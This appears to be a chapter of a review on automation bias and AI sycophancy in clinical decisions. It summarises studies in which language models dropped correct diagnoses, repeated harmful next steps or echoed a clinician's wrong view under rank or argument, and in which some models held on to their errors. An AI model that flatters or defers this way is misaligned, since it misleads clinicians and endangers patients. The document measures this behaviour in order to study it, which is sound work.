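Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make estimates for 20 images unaided, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen, and compared the two sets. The AI was a working image-recognition system with no errors planted by the researchers. Its estimates were accurate for about half the images and either too high or too low for the rest. It received only the image, not the expert's estimate, so the expert could not influence it.

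The researchers fitted a regression that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. Unlike the weight-of-advice formula, a regression can include cases where those two estimates match. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, so the AI's estimate seems to have counted almost as much as the expert's own.

The two-week gap makes that result hard to interpret. It reduced the chance that the experts would remember the images, but it also meant that they judged each image afresh. Imagine that they ignored the AI completely. Suppose the true share of tumour cells varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the errors in the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the second estimate are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 15 points for each. The regression would still give the AI's estimate a weight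 of

(1/15²) / (1/20² + 1/15² + 1/15²) ≈ 0.39

The AI's figure would help to predict the expert's second estimate even if the expert ignored it, because both depend on the same image. Real experts probably repeat some of their errors, which would make this apparent influence smaller, but measuring by how much requires another group to make both estimates without AI.

The experts probably used the advice, because their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. How much they used it is less certain than the figure of 0.44 suggests.

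The same problem affects a comparison of good and bad advice. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have been able to tell when to trust the AI, but a second look at an image could also bring them nearer to the truth, and so nearer to the AI's figure when the AI was more accurate.

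Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers suggest that hurried experts relied more on the AI to save effort. That is plausible, but hurried first estimates were also less accurate, and a less accurate first estimate predicts the final one less well even if the AI has no extra influence.

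By contrast, more experienced experts relied on the AI less. The researchers sorted the experts into four bands, from under five years in the field to over 15. On the version of the formula that runs from 0 to 1, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, so the expected difference between the least and most experienced bands is about 0.18. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but we can't tell whether their confidence caused that reliance or resulted from it.

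### Counting harmful switches

Some estimates matter mainly because they fall above or below a threshold. For one type of DNA test, at least 25% of the cells in a sample should be tumour cells, so an expert who wrongly estimates that a sample is above 25% may cause someone to trust an unreliable result. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) counts an estimate as correct if it falls on the same side of 25% as the true value. When the expert and the AI disagree about the side, there are four possible results, because either of them may be right and the expert may or may not switch to the AI's side.

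| First answer | AI's advice | Expert keeps her answer | Expert switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | She resists an error | Negative consultation |
| Wrong | Correct | She misses a correction | Positive consultation |

Of the 560 estimates that experts made with AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations and 29 were positive. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other fields of medicine found negative consultation rates of 6% to 11%.

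Those percentages are a poor measure of how readily experts give in to wrong advice. The 560 estimates include those where the AI was correct, so a negative consultation was impossible. Suppose the AI was wrong and the expert's first answer was correct on 100 estimates. Then experts gave in 38% of the time when they could have. If there were 300 such estimates, the rate would be 13%. A study should report this rate as well, since the share of all estimates also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

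Time pressure did not change the number of negative consultations, which was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown. The average error in those estimates was larger with the countdown (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), but the difference may be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much.

Some of the 38 switches may also have been unrelated to the AI. An expert who first answers 23% might answer 27% two weeks later without any advice. If the AI's estimate was also too high, her change counts as a negative consultation.

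If experts don't give an answer before seeing the AI's, the count includes even more errors that the AI did not cause. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents reading breast images, recorded automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion, so its count includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone.

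### When it is reasonable to follow wrong advice

Even when the AI causes an expert to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, switching may have been a sensible decision. Suppose a physician choosing between two diagnoses is right in 70% of cases, her AI assistant is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows what happens in 100 cases.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
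|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 63 | 7 |
| Physician wrong | 27 | 3 |

The physician and the assistant disagree in 34 cases, and the assistant is right in 27 of them. If the physician has no other way to tell who is right, she should accept its answer every time. She will then be right in 90 cases instead of 70, but she will have seven negative consultations. That is the same 7% that the pathologists had, even though she is making the best use she can of the advice.

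In this example, helpful switches outnumber harmful ones by 27 to 7, but among the pathologists, harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29. The pathologists' average error still fell. This is possible because the count of switches includes even a small move across the 25% threshold but leaves out a large improvement that stays on one side of it.

To call a switch harmful deference, researchers need to show that the expert had good reason to reject the advice, not just that the result was bad. For instance, a finding in the chart may have contradicted the advice, or she may have known that the assistant was often wrong in such cases. The trial by Qazi and colleagues comes closer to showing this than a simple count of switches, because the researchers intended its errors to be ones a trained doctor could spot. The evidence would be stronger if another group of physicians had reviewed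 the flawed recommendations with instructions to look for errors. Errors that this group also missed would be too subtle to be evidence of careless deference.

How far the AI moves participants also depends on how accurate they believe it is. Radiologists who have just seen ten correct suggestions have some reason to trust the eleventh. A physician who knew that half the recommendations contained errors, as they did in Qazi's flawed group, would have reason to check every one. Researchers should therefore report what they told participants about the AI's accuracy and what participants could have learned about it during the study.

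### Experts who reject correct advice

Experts can also lose accuracy by trusting an AI too little. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that their pathologists were largely unwilling to accept advice, correct or not, that contradicted their first judgment. Only 67 of the 560 estimates were switches to the AI's side of the threshold. The researchers therefore suggest that automation bias may not be the main bias in AI-assisted medical decisions. To judge how stubborn the experts were, we would also need the number of times they and the AI disagreed, which must be well below 560.

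This reluctance is consistent with the weight of 0.44, because an expert can move a long way towards the AI without changing sides. If she first says 60% and the AI's figure is 20%, a weight of 0.44 moves her about 18 points, to 42%, which is still above the threshold.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found what may be another case of experts making too little use of good advice. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult vignettes with conventional references alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a physician who copied its answers would probably have done much better.

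The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. They also suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts and so received worse advice than the answers that scored 92%. The trial tested neither explanation. Because the physicians wrote their own prompts, their opinions could also have influenced GPT-4's replies. A follow-up could give physicians the model's 92% answers as fixed text. If their scores stayed near 76%, prompting would no longer be a plausible explanation.

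*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, only two of which used participants with expertise in the subject or in AI. Most of what researchers know about measuring it therefore comes from novices, who may be less able than experts to spot wrong advice.

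A study needs both correct and incorrect advice to measure appropriate reliance. If all the advice were wrong, a physician who ignored every suggestion would get a perfect result, and participants might also notice this and stop listening to the assistant. A physician who accepted everything would look best if the advice were always correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that used both. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice pushed their accuracy below the baseline.

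Suppose Dr A accepts 90% of correct advice that contradicts her and 60% of wrong advice, while Dr B accepts 40% and 10%. Both accept correct advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice, so by that measure they are equally good at telling the two apart, though Dr A is more willing to switch. A study with only wrong advice would make Dr B look far less biased.

Whether Dr A or Dr B does better depends on how often the assistant is right when it disagrees with them. If the assistant is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and the physician's first answer is right in the other 20, Dr A ends up right in 80 cases (72 corrections accepted and 8 errors resisted) and Dr B in 50 (32 and 18). If the assistant is right in only 20 of the 100, Dr A ends up right in 50 and Dr B in 80. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its own assistant is right when it disagrees with its physicians before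 deciding whether they should trust it more or less.

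## Measuring how far the expert moves the AI

An assistant's accuracy on cases it reads alone may not hold once physicians tell it what they suspect. Researchers can measure how far those suspicions change its answers by showing it the same patient again in a new conversation, where it has no memory of the first reading. They can't erase a physician's memory this way, so the pathologists in the last section had to wait two weeks between readings.

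### The paired run

The method is called a paired run here, and it has four steps.

1. Give the model the case alone and ask for its possible diagnoses and next steps. This is the blind output.
2. In a new conversation, give it the same case and instructions, plus the clinician's view. This is the exposed output.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Count how often the clinician's items appear in each set of answers, and subtract the blind rate from the exposed rate.

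The result is the content steering. To use invented numbers, suppose the physician with the breathless patient lists four possible diagnoses, and a researcher runs the model 20 times with her list and 20 times without it.

| Diagnosis | On her list? | Blind runs naming it | Exposed runs naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Yes | 18 | 20 |
| Pneumonia | Yes | 15 | 18 |
| Chronic lung disease | Yes | 11 | 17 |
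| Kidney failure | Yes | 4 | 13 |
| Clot in the lung | No | 16 | 9 |

The model named her diagnoses 48 times out of a possible 80 (60%) without seeing her list, and 68 times (85%) after seeing it. Her influence is the difference, 25 percentage points, so the 85% overlap alone would overstate it.

The last row shows a change that overlap doesn't measure. The model named a clot, which was not on her list, in only nine exposed runs, down from 16. For this patient, that loss matters more than any of the additions, so a researcher should also track the correct diagnosis, whether or not the clinician named it.

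A high blind rate limits how much steering a study can detect, as with the traveller's malaria. Heart failure could appear in only two more runs, so a study should report the blind rate next to the difference.

Repeating runs matters most when we want to know which answers changed. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, ran 200 cases on five chatbots, once per condition. The chatbots got 53.5% to 65.0% of cases right with a neutral prompt, and 28.5% to 44.0% when the prompt added that a radiologist had favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out over 200 cases, so chance can't explain a drop that large. But if a model is right on a given case 60% of the time, two neutral runs will give one right answer and one wrong answer 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). With one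 run per condition, we can't tell these random changes from the ones the radiologist's opinion caused.

### Steering in 61 published cases

Lopez and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of this kind. They took 61 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each text off before the clinicians began to discuss the diagnosis. The expert input, which they extracted from the discussion, listed the diagnoses the clinicians had considered, including the correct one, and the tests and consultations that led to it. To make a misleading version, they deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the tests and consultations with next steps an inexperienced physician might propose.

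The study tested eight models at different settings, 21 variants in all. Most of the settings controlled how much a model reasons before it answers. Each variant was run on every case 20 times with neither input, 20 times with the expert input and 20 times with the misleading input, for 3,660 runs per variant. The instructions were to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

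| Share of runs (median across variants) | Case alone | With expert input |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more diagnoses shared with the clinician | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| No shared diagnoses | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three or more next steps shared | 20.3% | 53.8% |
| No shared next steps | 9.1% | 1.9% |

Clinicians had more influence on the next steps the models proposed than on the diagnoses the models gave. The share of runs with three or more shared next steps rose by about 34 points, while the share with three or more shared diagnoses rose by about 28. The right-hand column alone gives the opposite impression because the models and clinicians, having read the same case, would have agreed on many diagnoses anyway.

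Across the model variants, the rise in the share of the clinician's diagnoses that appeared in the model's list ranged from 10.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting to 48.5 for Qwen3-80B-A3B-Instruct. For next steps, the rise ranged from 7.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting to 53.0 for GPT-4o. Overlap also rose when the researchers gave GPT-4o real clinicians' notes from a trial covered in a later section.

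### Copying the right answer

With the expert input, the share of the models' lists that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 points. All 21 variants improved, by 9.2 to 44.2 points.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the clinician's list contained the answer. A program that pasted her list under its own would include the correct diagnosis every time without any medical knowledge. Its additions wouldn't help her, since she had already thought of them.

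The figures for Qwen3-80B-A3B-Instruct look a lot like copying. After seeing the expert input, it named the correct diagnosis 44.2 points more often and the clinician's diagnoses in general 48.5 points more often. If it had been checking her suggestions against the case, we would expect the correct one to gain more than the others. This isn't conclusive, because the correct diagnosis may have been on the model's list more often to begin with, leaving it less room to rise.

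All 21 variants also put the correct diagnosis first more often. Copying from the clinician's list would not achieve this unless the correct diagnosis was already near the top of that list. A model may leave out a rare disease but correctly identify it as a fit once somebody names it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *ROUNDS* when they gave models a wrong diagnosis after the case, either alone or with the correct one. GPT-5-mini's final answer was right in about 76% of cases with no advice, 59.4% when the advice named only the wrong diagnosis, and 82.9% when it named both without indicating which had more support.

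Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate reasoning from copying. A study could come closer by giving the model a clinician's list with one correct diagnosis and several wrong ones that seem about equally plausible at first. If seeing the list raised the model's chance of suggesting each diagnosis by the same amount, the model would be copying. Only an extra rise for the correct diagnosis would be evidence of judgment.

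### Misleading input

The misleading input lowered the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically reliable in 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and LLaMA-3.3-70B lost 17.2. GPT-5 lost 10.4 with its reasoning switched off but only 1.7 to 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro's share hardly changed.

The expert input gave the models the answer, while the misleading input only left it out, so the 20.4 and 5.4 figures don't show that clinicians help models four times as much as they harm them. No clinician in this part of the study insisted on a wrong diagnosis. The balance of help and harm in a hospital also depends on how often its clinicians miss the diagnosis.

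Reasoning may protect models less well when the clinician insists. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models often used their reasoning to justify a user's wrong suggestion when the suggestion came with authority.

The effect also varies widely between cases, which an average can hide. Lopez and colleagues had 25 lists from real clinicians who had missed the diagnosis, spread over five cases, and ran GPT-4o 20 times with and without each list. When their counts are pooled, the correct diagnosis appeared in 96% of runs without the clinician's list and 61% with it. Nearly all of that drop came from one case, where the rate fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. In three of the other cases, the rate stayed at 100%. A study with only a few cases could therefore find a huge effect or none, depending on which cases it included.

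### Harmful next steps

The misleading input also contained 246 next steps that clinicians rated as potentially harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. Some would delay the diagnosis, postpone needed treatment or subject the patient to needless procedures. GPT-4o repeated 89.8% of the mildly harmful steps and 77.8% of those that could cause death. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting repeated 59.3% and 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 39.0% and 11.1%. The percentages imply that only 27 steps were in the most serious group.

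These figures should be read carefully, because a step counted as repeated if it appeared in any of the 20 runs. A model with a 5% chance of proposing a step in each run would propose it at least once in 20 runs 64% of the time. Across all variants, 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps appeared at least once, but only 5.3% appeared in more than half the runs. Lopez and colleagues use that gap to filter out harmful advice. A later section discusses this filter and their other remedies.

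The figures also include steps that the models would have proposed without the clinician. Subtracting this blind rate leaves a rise in harmful steps of 34.2 points per run for GPT-4o and about half a point at most for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but apparently it would have suggested most of them occasionally anyway. Hiding the clinician's notes would not help with that, because the problem is in the model.

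### When the clinician argues

So far the clinician has only handed over a list. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues had the model choose a final diagnosis and then sent a clinician's argument against it. If the model had chosen correctly, the clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis. If it had chosen wrongly, the clinician argued for the correct one. This produces two measurements:

- **Corrigibility** is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects after hearing the argument for the right diagnosis.
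- **Resilience** is the share of initially correct answers that it keeps after hearing the argument for a wrong one.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning variants | 26.3–27.5% | 92.7–94.4% |
| Qwen3-80B-A3B-Thinking | 11.9% | 93.4% |

Lopez and colleagues call models like GPT-4o conformist, because GPT-4o accepted practically every argument, right or wrong. They call the GPT-5 reasoning variants dogmatic, because they kept most of their correct answers but also nearly three-quarters of their mistakes, even though the correct diagnosis was already on their lists.

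A single agreement score can't distinguish a model that gives way mostly when the expert is right from one that gives way just as often when she is wrong. Suppose a clinician disagrees with two models 100 times each, and in each set she is right 50 times and the model is right the other 50. The first model gives way in 45 of the 50 disagreements where she is right and in five of the 50 where she is wrong. The second gives way in 25 of the 50 in both situations. Both models end up agreeing with her half the time, but the first ends up right in 90 cases and the second in 50.

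Which model is safest also depends on how often the clinician is right, just as the choice between Dr A and Dr B depended on the assistant, so the table alone can't settle it. If she is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, GPT-4o ends up right in about 81 and a GPT-5 reasoning variant in about 40. If she is right in only 20, GPT-4o ends up right in about 22 and the GPT-5 variant in about 81. The two do equally well when she is right about 55% of the time. At that point GPT-5 with its reasoning off would do better than either, ending up right in about 72 of 100, because it accepted correct arguments 41 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was about 21 points for the reasoning variants and three for GPT-4o.

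These comparisons are rough because corrigibility and resilience are measured on different cases. A stronger model gets the easier cases right at the start, so its corrigibility depends on the hard ones that remain, where even a good argument may look weak.

In 20 of the 21 variants, the model also gave way more often to a wrong diagnosis that the published discussion had found hard to dismiss than to one the discussion had set aside or an implausible one. The effect of giving reasons varied by model. GPT-5 with its reasoning off abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and 16.5% when she only named it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). The researchers suggest that it may examine stated reasons critically but take a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, though they did not test this.

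### What makes a clinician persuasive

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, used 308 five-option multiple-choice questions about patients and added a sentence saying which answer a clinician had chosen. They varied only the clinician's rank. Their persuasion rate is how often the model switched to the clinician's answer when it had originally given a different one.

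| Model | Student | Resident | Attending physician | Specialist in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

When the clinician's answer was wrong, GPT-4o gave that same answer 5.9% of the time if it came from a student and 16.7% of the time if it came from a specialist. To measure the clinician's effect, we need to subtract how often the model would have given that answer alone. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o was wrong on 28.6% of the questions. If the researchers tried each of the four wrong options in turn, the model would have given the clinician's answer about 7% of the time without seeing it. The student therefore had no visible effect, and the specialist raised the rate by about ten points.

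GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 seemed to move away from students' opinions. When a student gave the correct answer, the models' accuracy was 3.2 and 4.2 points lower, respectively, than with no opinion. It rose by 10.1 and 8.8 points when a specialist gave the correct answer.

A model that has to combine opinions should take rank into account, because specialists are right more often than students. In these experiments, though, the researchers decided who was right, so rank carried no information. As with the wheel of fortune, this makes the movement easy to measure, but we can't learn from it whether the model gives specialists too much credit in practice.

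Comparisons of high- and low-ranked sources can easily mislead if the messages differ in more than the source. Fang and colleagues gave seven models 1,035 cases, then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. All seven models were less accurate with the clinicians' message, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. But the two messages also differed in other wording, and each followed a separate conversation. When the researchers tested GPT-5-mini with the same conversation and wording, changing only the source, the difference fell from about 14 points to 6.9. Roughly half of the apparent effect of being a clinician may therefore have come from something else.

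A claimed track record had an even stronger effect than rank in the study by Zhu and colleagues. They told the model that it and the physician had both judged nine earlier patients. GPT-4o's persuasion rate was 0.8% when the physician had supposedly been wrong every time and the model right, and 18.8% when the record was reversed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 2.4% and 16.6%. The model never saw the nine patients, but if the record were true, it would be an excellent reason to defer, and the models arguably should have deferred more. The prompts also changed both the physician's reliability and the model's own, so we can't tell which mattered.

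Arguments mattered most. In this experiment, GPT-4o answered first and then received a differing opinion from a physician. The arguments for correct answers came from the question set's explanations, and GPT-4o wrote the arguments for wrong answers.

| What the physician offered | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| An answer and a senior title | 3.8% | 28.3% |
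| An answer and an argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| All three | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o accepted correct arguments three times as often as incorrect ones, but a fluent argument for a wrong answer still overturned nearly a third of its correct answers. These rates may not apply to real physicians, because GPT-4o wrote the arguments itself, and a tired physician's two-line note might be less persuasive.

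Researchers can't use a model's stated confidence to find the answers that a clinician has changed. In one of Zhu's tests, after GPT-4o heard from a physician with a perfect record, its stated confidence averaged 91.5 out of 100 for wrong answers and 92.0 for correct ones. Mammen and colleagues found that a small reasoning model became more certain of a wrong answer when a board-certified physician had endorsed it.

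### Whether the model has already answered

A physician can mention her suspicion in her first message, or ask for the model's opinion and then disagree with it. Ping and colleagues compared the two in 1.2 million trials, using 500 medical questions and a false claim for each. The models endorsed the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question and in 6.99% when it came as a challenge to an answer they had already given.

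The two percentages measure different events, so they don't show that commitment makes a model weaker. In the first arrangement, the researchers counted any wrong answer that matched the claim, including answers the model might have given without it. In the second, they kept only trials in which the model's first answer was correct, so every failure was a reversal. The second arrangement also adds an open contradiction. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study with questions from the same source found the opposite, with more failures when the false claim came first.

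Self-described physicians were more likely than laypeople to win the model over in both arrangements, with 2.62 times the odds when the claim came as a challenge and 1.83 times in the other arrangement. Zhu and colleagues had a user tell GPT-4o ten times in a row that it was wrong. The model changed a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of cases when the user simply disagreed, but in only 8.3% when the disagreement came from a senior physician. Rank may therefore make a user more persuasive in one kind of conversation and not in another, so a study should test the kind that its physicians actually have.

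The effect of invented evidence also depended on when the user made the false claim. Adding several fake sources raised the rate of endorsement from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim came with the question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the claim challenged an answer the model had already given. This may be because the models examined the user's evidence more after they had answered, as two of them did in their written reasoning.

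Different kinds of invention may explain why this seems to contradict Zhu's result, in which an invented argument was highly effective after GPT-4o had answered. Ping's users cited a fake article or guideline, which a model can dismiss as unfamiliar, while Zhu's physicians built their arguments from the patient's real symptoms. This is only a guess, because the models and question formats also differed.

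In the study by Ping and colleagues, how often a model gave in depended more on the type of question than on which model it was. The models gave in on 16.6% of trials about how common a disease is or who is at risk, but on no more than 5.5% in any other category. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026) similarly found that models changed their answers more readily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. Rates from exam questions, like Zhu's, may therefore overstate how easily a physician would sway a model on a difficult case.

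### Varying how wrong the clinician is

A model that follows a wrong suggestion may have judged it plausible, or may have given way because someone objected. To separate these, a researcher can vary how wrong the suggestion is. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, did this with simulated patients, and the method would work equally well with clinicians. Their patients insisted on one of five things without adding any new symptoms:

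- the correct diagnosis
- a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one
- a real but unrelated disease
- a problem in an unrelated organ
- a disease that does not exist

A model that weighs suggestions against the case should follow them less often as they get worse. If it accepts an invented disease as readily as a close alternative, the content of the suggestion evidently doesn't matter much.

The researchers also used two controls in which the patient named no diagnosis. In one, the patient asked a neutral question, which shows how much the model's list drifts as a conversation goes on. In the other, the patient expressed doubt without offering an alternative, which shows the effect of disagreement alone. A study of physicians could subtract both effects to find out how much the physicians' suggestions contributed.

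It also helps to record which wrong answers replace the AI's correct ones. Fang and colleagues looked at correct diagnoses that models changed to wrong ones after receiving clinicians' opinions. For MedGemma-27B, a model trained for medicine, 97.2% of the replacements matched the clinicians' suggestion, compared with only 49.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. The clinicians' opinions apparently led GPT-OSS-20B to drop correct diagnoses even when it didn't adopt theirs, so measuring only its agreement with the clinicians would miss about half of the damage.

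### Newer models

Many of the most striking figures come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced long ago. Lopez and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Qwen3, all of which have since had successors. Two other groups, Zhu and colleagues and Manoranjan and colleagues, tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but neither repeated the experiment on corrigibility and resilience.

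Results from newer models are mixed. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* tested five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, on 200 invented cases. Users in nine roles, some with authority, challenged treatment recommendations that the models had got right, and the models gave in 7.1% of the time. That is far below GPT-4o's 97% in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, but the cases and arguments were different. With their reasoning modes off, the chatbots that Geduk and colleagues tested in March 2026, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, still lost a large share of their correct answers because of one sentence about a radiologist's opinion.

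The fairest comparison across model generations is within a single experiment. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions and the same sentence about a specialist. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate than GPT-4o without the specialist (80.8% against 71.4%), but it switched to the specialist's answer slightly more often.

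## When the AI returns the expert's own view as a second opinion

In a false confirmation, the AI agrees with an expert who is wrong, and the error goes uncorrected. The AI may be repeating the expert's hunch, as in the loop, or making a mistake it would have made anyway. Either way, she may commit correlation neglect by treating the two opinions as independent evidence when they share a source, such as her own remark or a chart they both read.

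### What agreement is worth

Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her answer to a question with two possible answers. She asks an adviser who is right 80% of the time, has not heard her view, and makes errors unrelated to hers. The adviser agrees with her.

Before she asked, the odds that she was right were 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. The adviser agrees 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong, so agreement multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. They become 9.33 to 1, so she can be about 90% sure she is right.

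Now suppose the adviser repeats her answer half the time and judges the question independently the other half. The chance of agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if she is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if she is wrong. Agreement multiplies her odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives 3.5 to 1, or about 78%. An adviser who always repeats her answer agrees whether she is right or wrong, so her confidence should stay at 70%.

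The same arithmetic applies to 100 such questions, of which she gets 70 right.

| Adviser | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Share of agreements in which she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 90% |
| Echoes half the time | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 78% |
| Always echoes | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% |

If she mistakes the adviser who echoes her half the time for an independent one, she will expect to be wrong 10% of the time when they agree, but she will be wrong 22% of the time.

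The half-echoing adviser disagrees only when it judges independently, so its disagreement is as informative as the independent adviser's. It still divides her odds by four and should leave her about 37% sure. But the half-echoing adviser disagrees in only 19 of the 100 cases, compared with 38 for the independent adviser.

That loss of disagreement matters to a debate in medical ethics. *AI and XAI second opinion* explains that Kempt and Nagel favour using AI for second opinions except when it diverges significantly from the physician, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. If another physician reviews only the cases where the AI disagrees, that physician would see 24 of the expert's 30 errors with an independent AI, 12 with the half-echoing one, and none with one that always echoes the expert.

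Current models seem to fall between these extremes. In Manoranjan and colleagues' simulated consultations, models replaced their leading diagnosis with the patient's close but wrong suggestion 32.1% of the time after three turns of pressure. Physicians may influence models more or less than patients do. If an adviser echoed the expert a third of the time, agreement would justify about 81% confidence in the expert's view. A hospital could estimate how often its own assistant echoes the expert by measuring content steering.

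### Examples chosen to fit a hypothesis

A model usually gives reasons for its conclusion. It may list the swollen ankles, the blood pressure and the breathlessness, and each can look like new evidence of heart failure.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a user who reasons perfectly but is mistaken about where her evidence comes from. She forms a hypothesis, h\*, from some initial data, d₀, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h\* and draw its next example, d₁, from the real world. After enough such examples she would settle on the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses she considered. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example of the kind she would expect to see if h\* were true. She treats it as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule:

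p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

As she sees more examples of this kind, her probability for h\* approaches 1 whether or not h\* is true, even if she has no confirmation bias of her own.

Averaged over many users, though, belief stays the same. Imagine 100 physicians who read the same chart and think heart failure 70% likely and a clot 30% likely. In the model, each user randomly picks which hypothesis to state, in proportion to her belief, so 70 type heart failure and 30 type a clot. After enough supporting examples, the 70 are almost certain of heart failure and the 30 are almost certain of a clot, but the group's average probability for heart failure is still 70%.

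Real physicians would probably all type the likelier diagnosis, heart failure. All 100 would then become almost certain of it, and the average would rise too. The average stays unchanged only if physicians choose at random which diagnosis to type, but they become unjustifiably certain either way.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 lay participants, using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1-Chat showed them another sequence. To someone who had guessed "increases by two", it might show 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so the AI could mislead people without showing them anything false.

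| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot hurt participants' performance about as much as the one instructed to confirm their guess. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but not which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The default chatbot's poor result therefore probably comes from its choice of examples rather than from a flattering tone.

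Oddly, random sequences worked better than ones chosen to contradict the guess. A sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers", while random sequences may have ruled out both.

More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. This difference can't explain the main result, because even if everyone who dropped out of the random group would have failed, about 25% of that group would still have found the rule.

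### A user who expects flattery

Warning experts that an assistant may flatter them should help, because they can then discount its agreement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how much such a warning would help a perfectly rational user.

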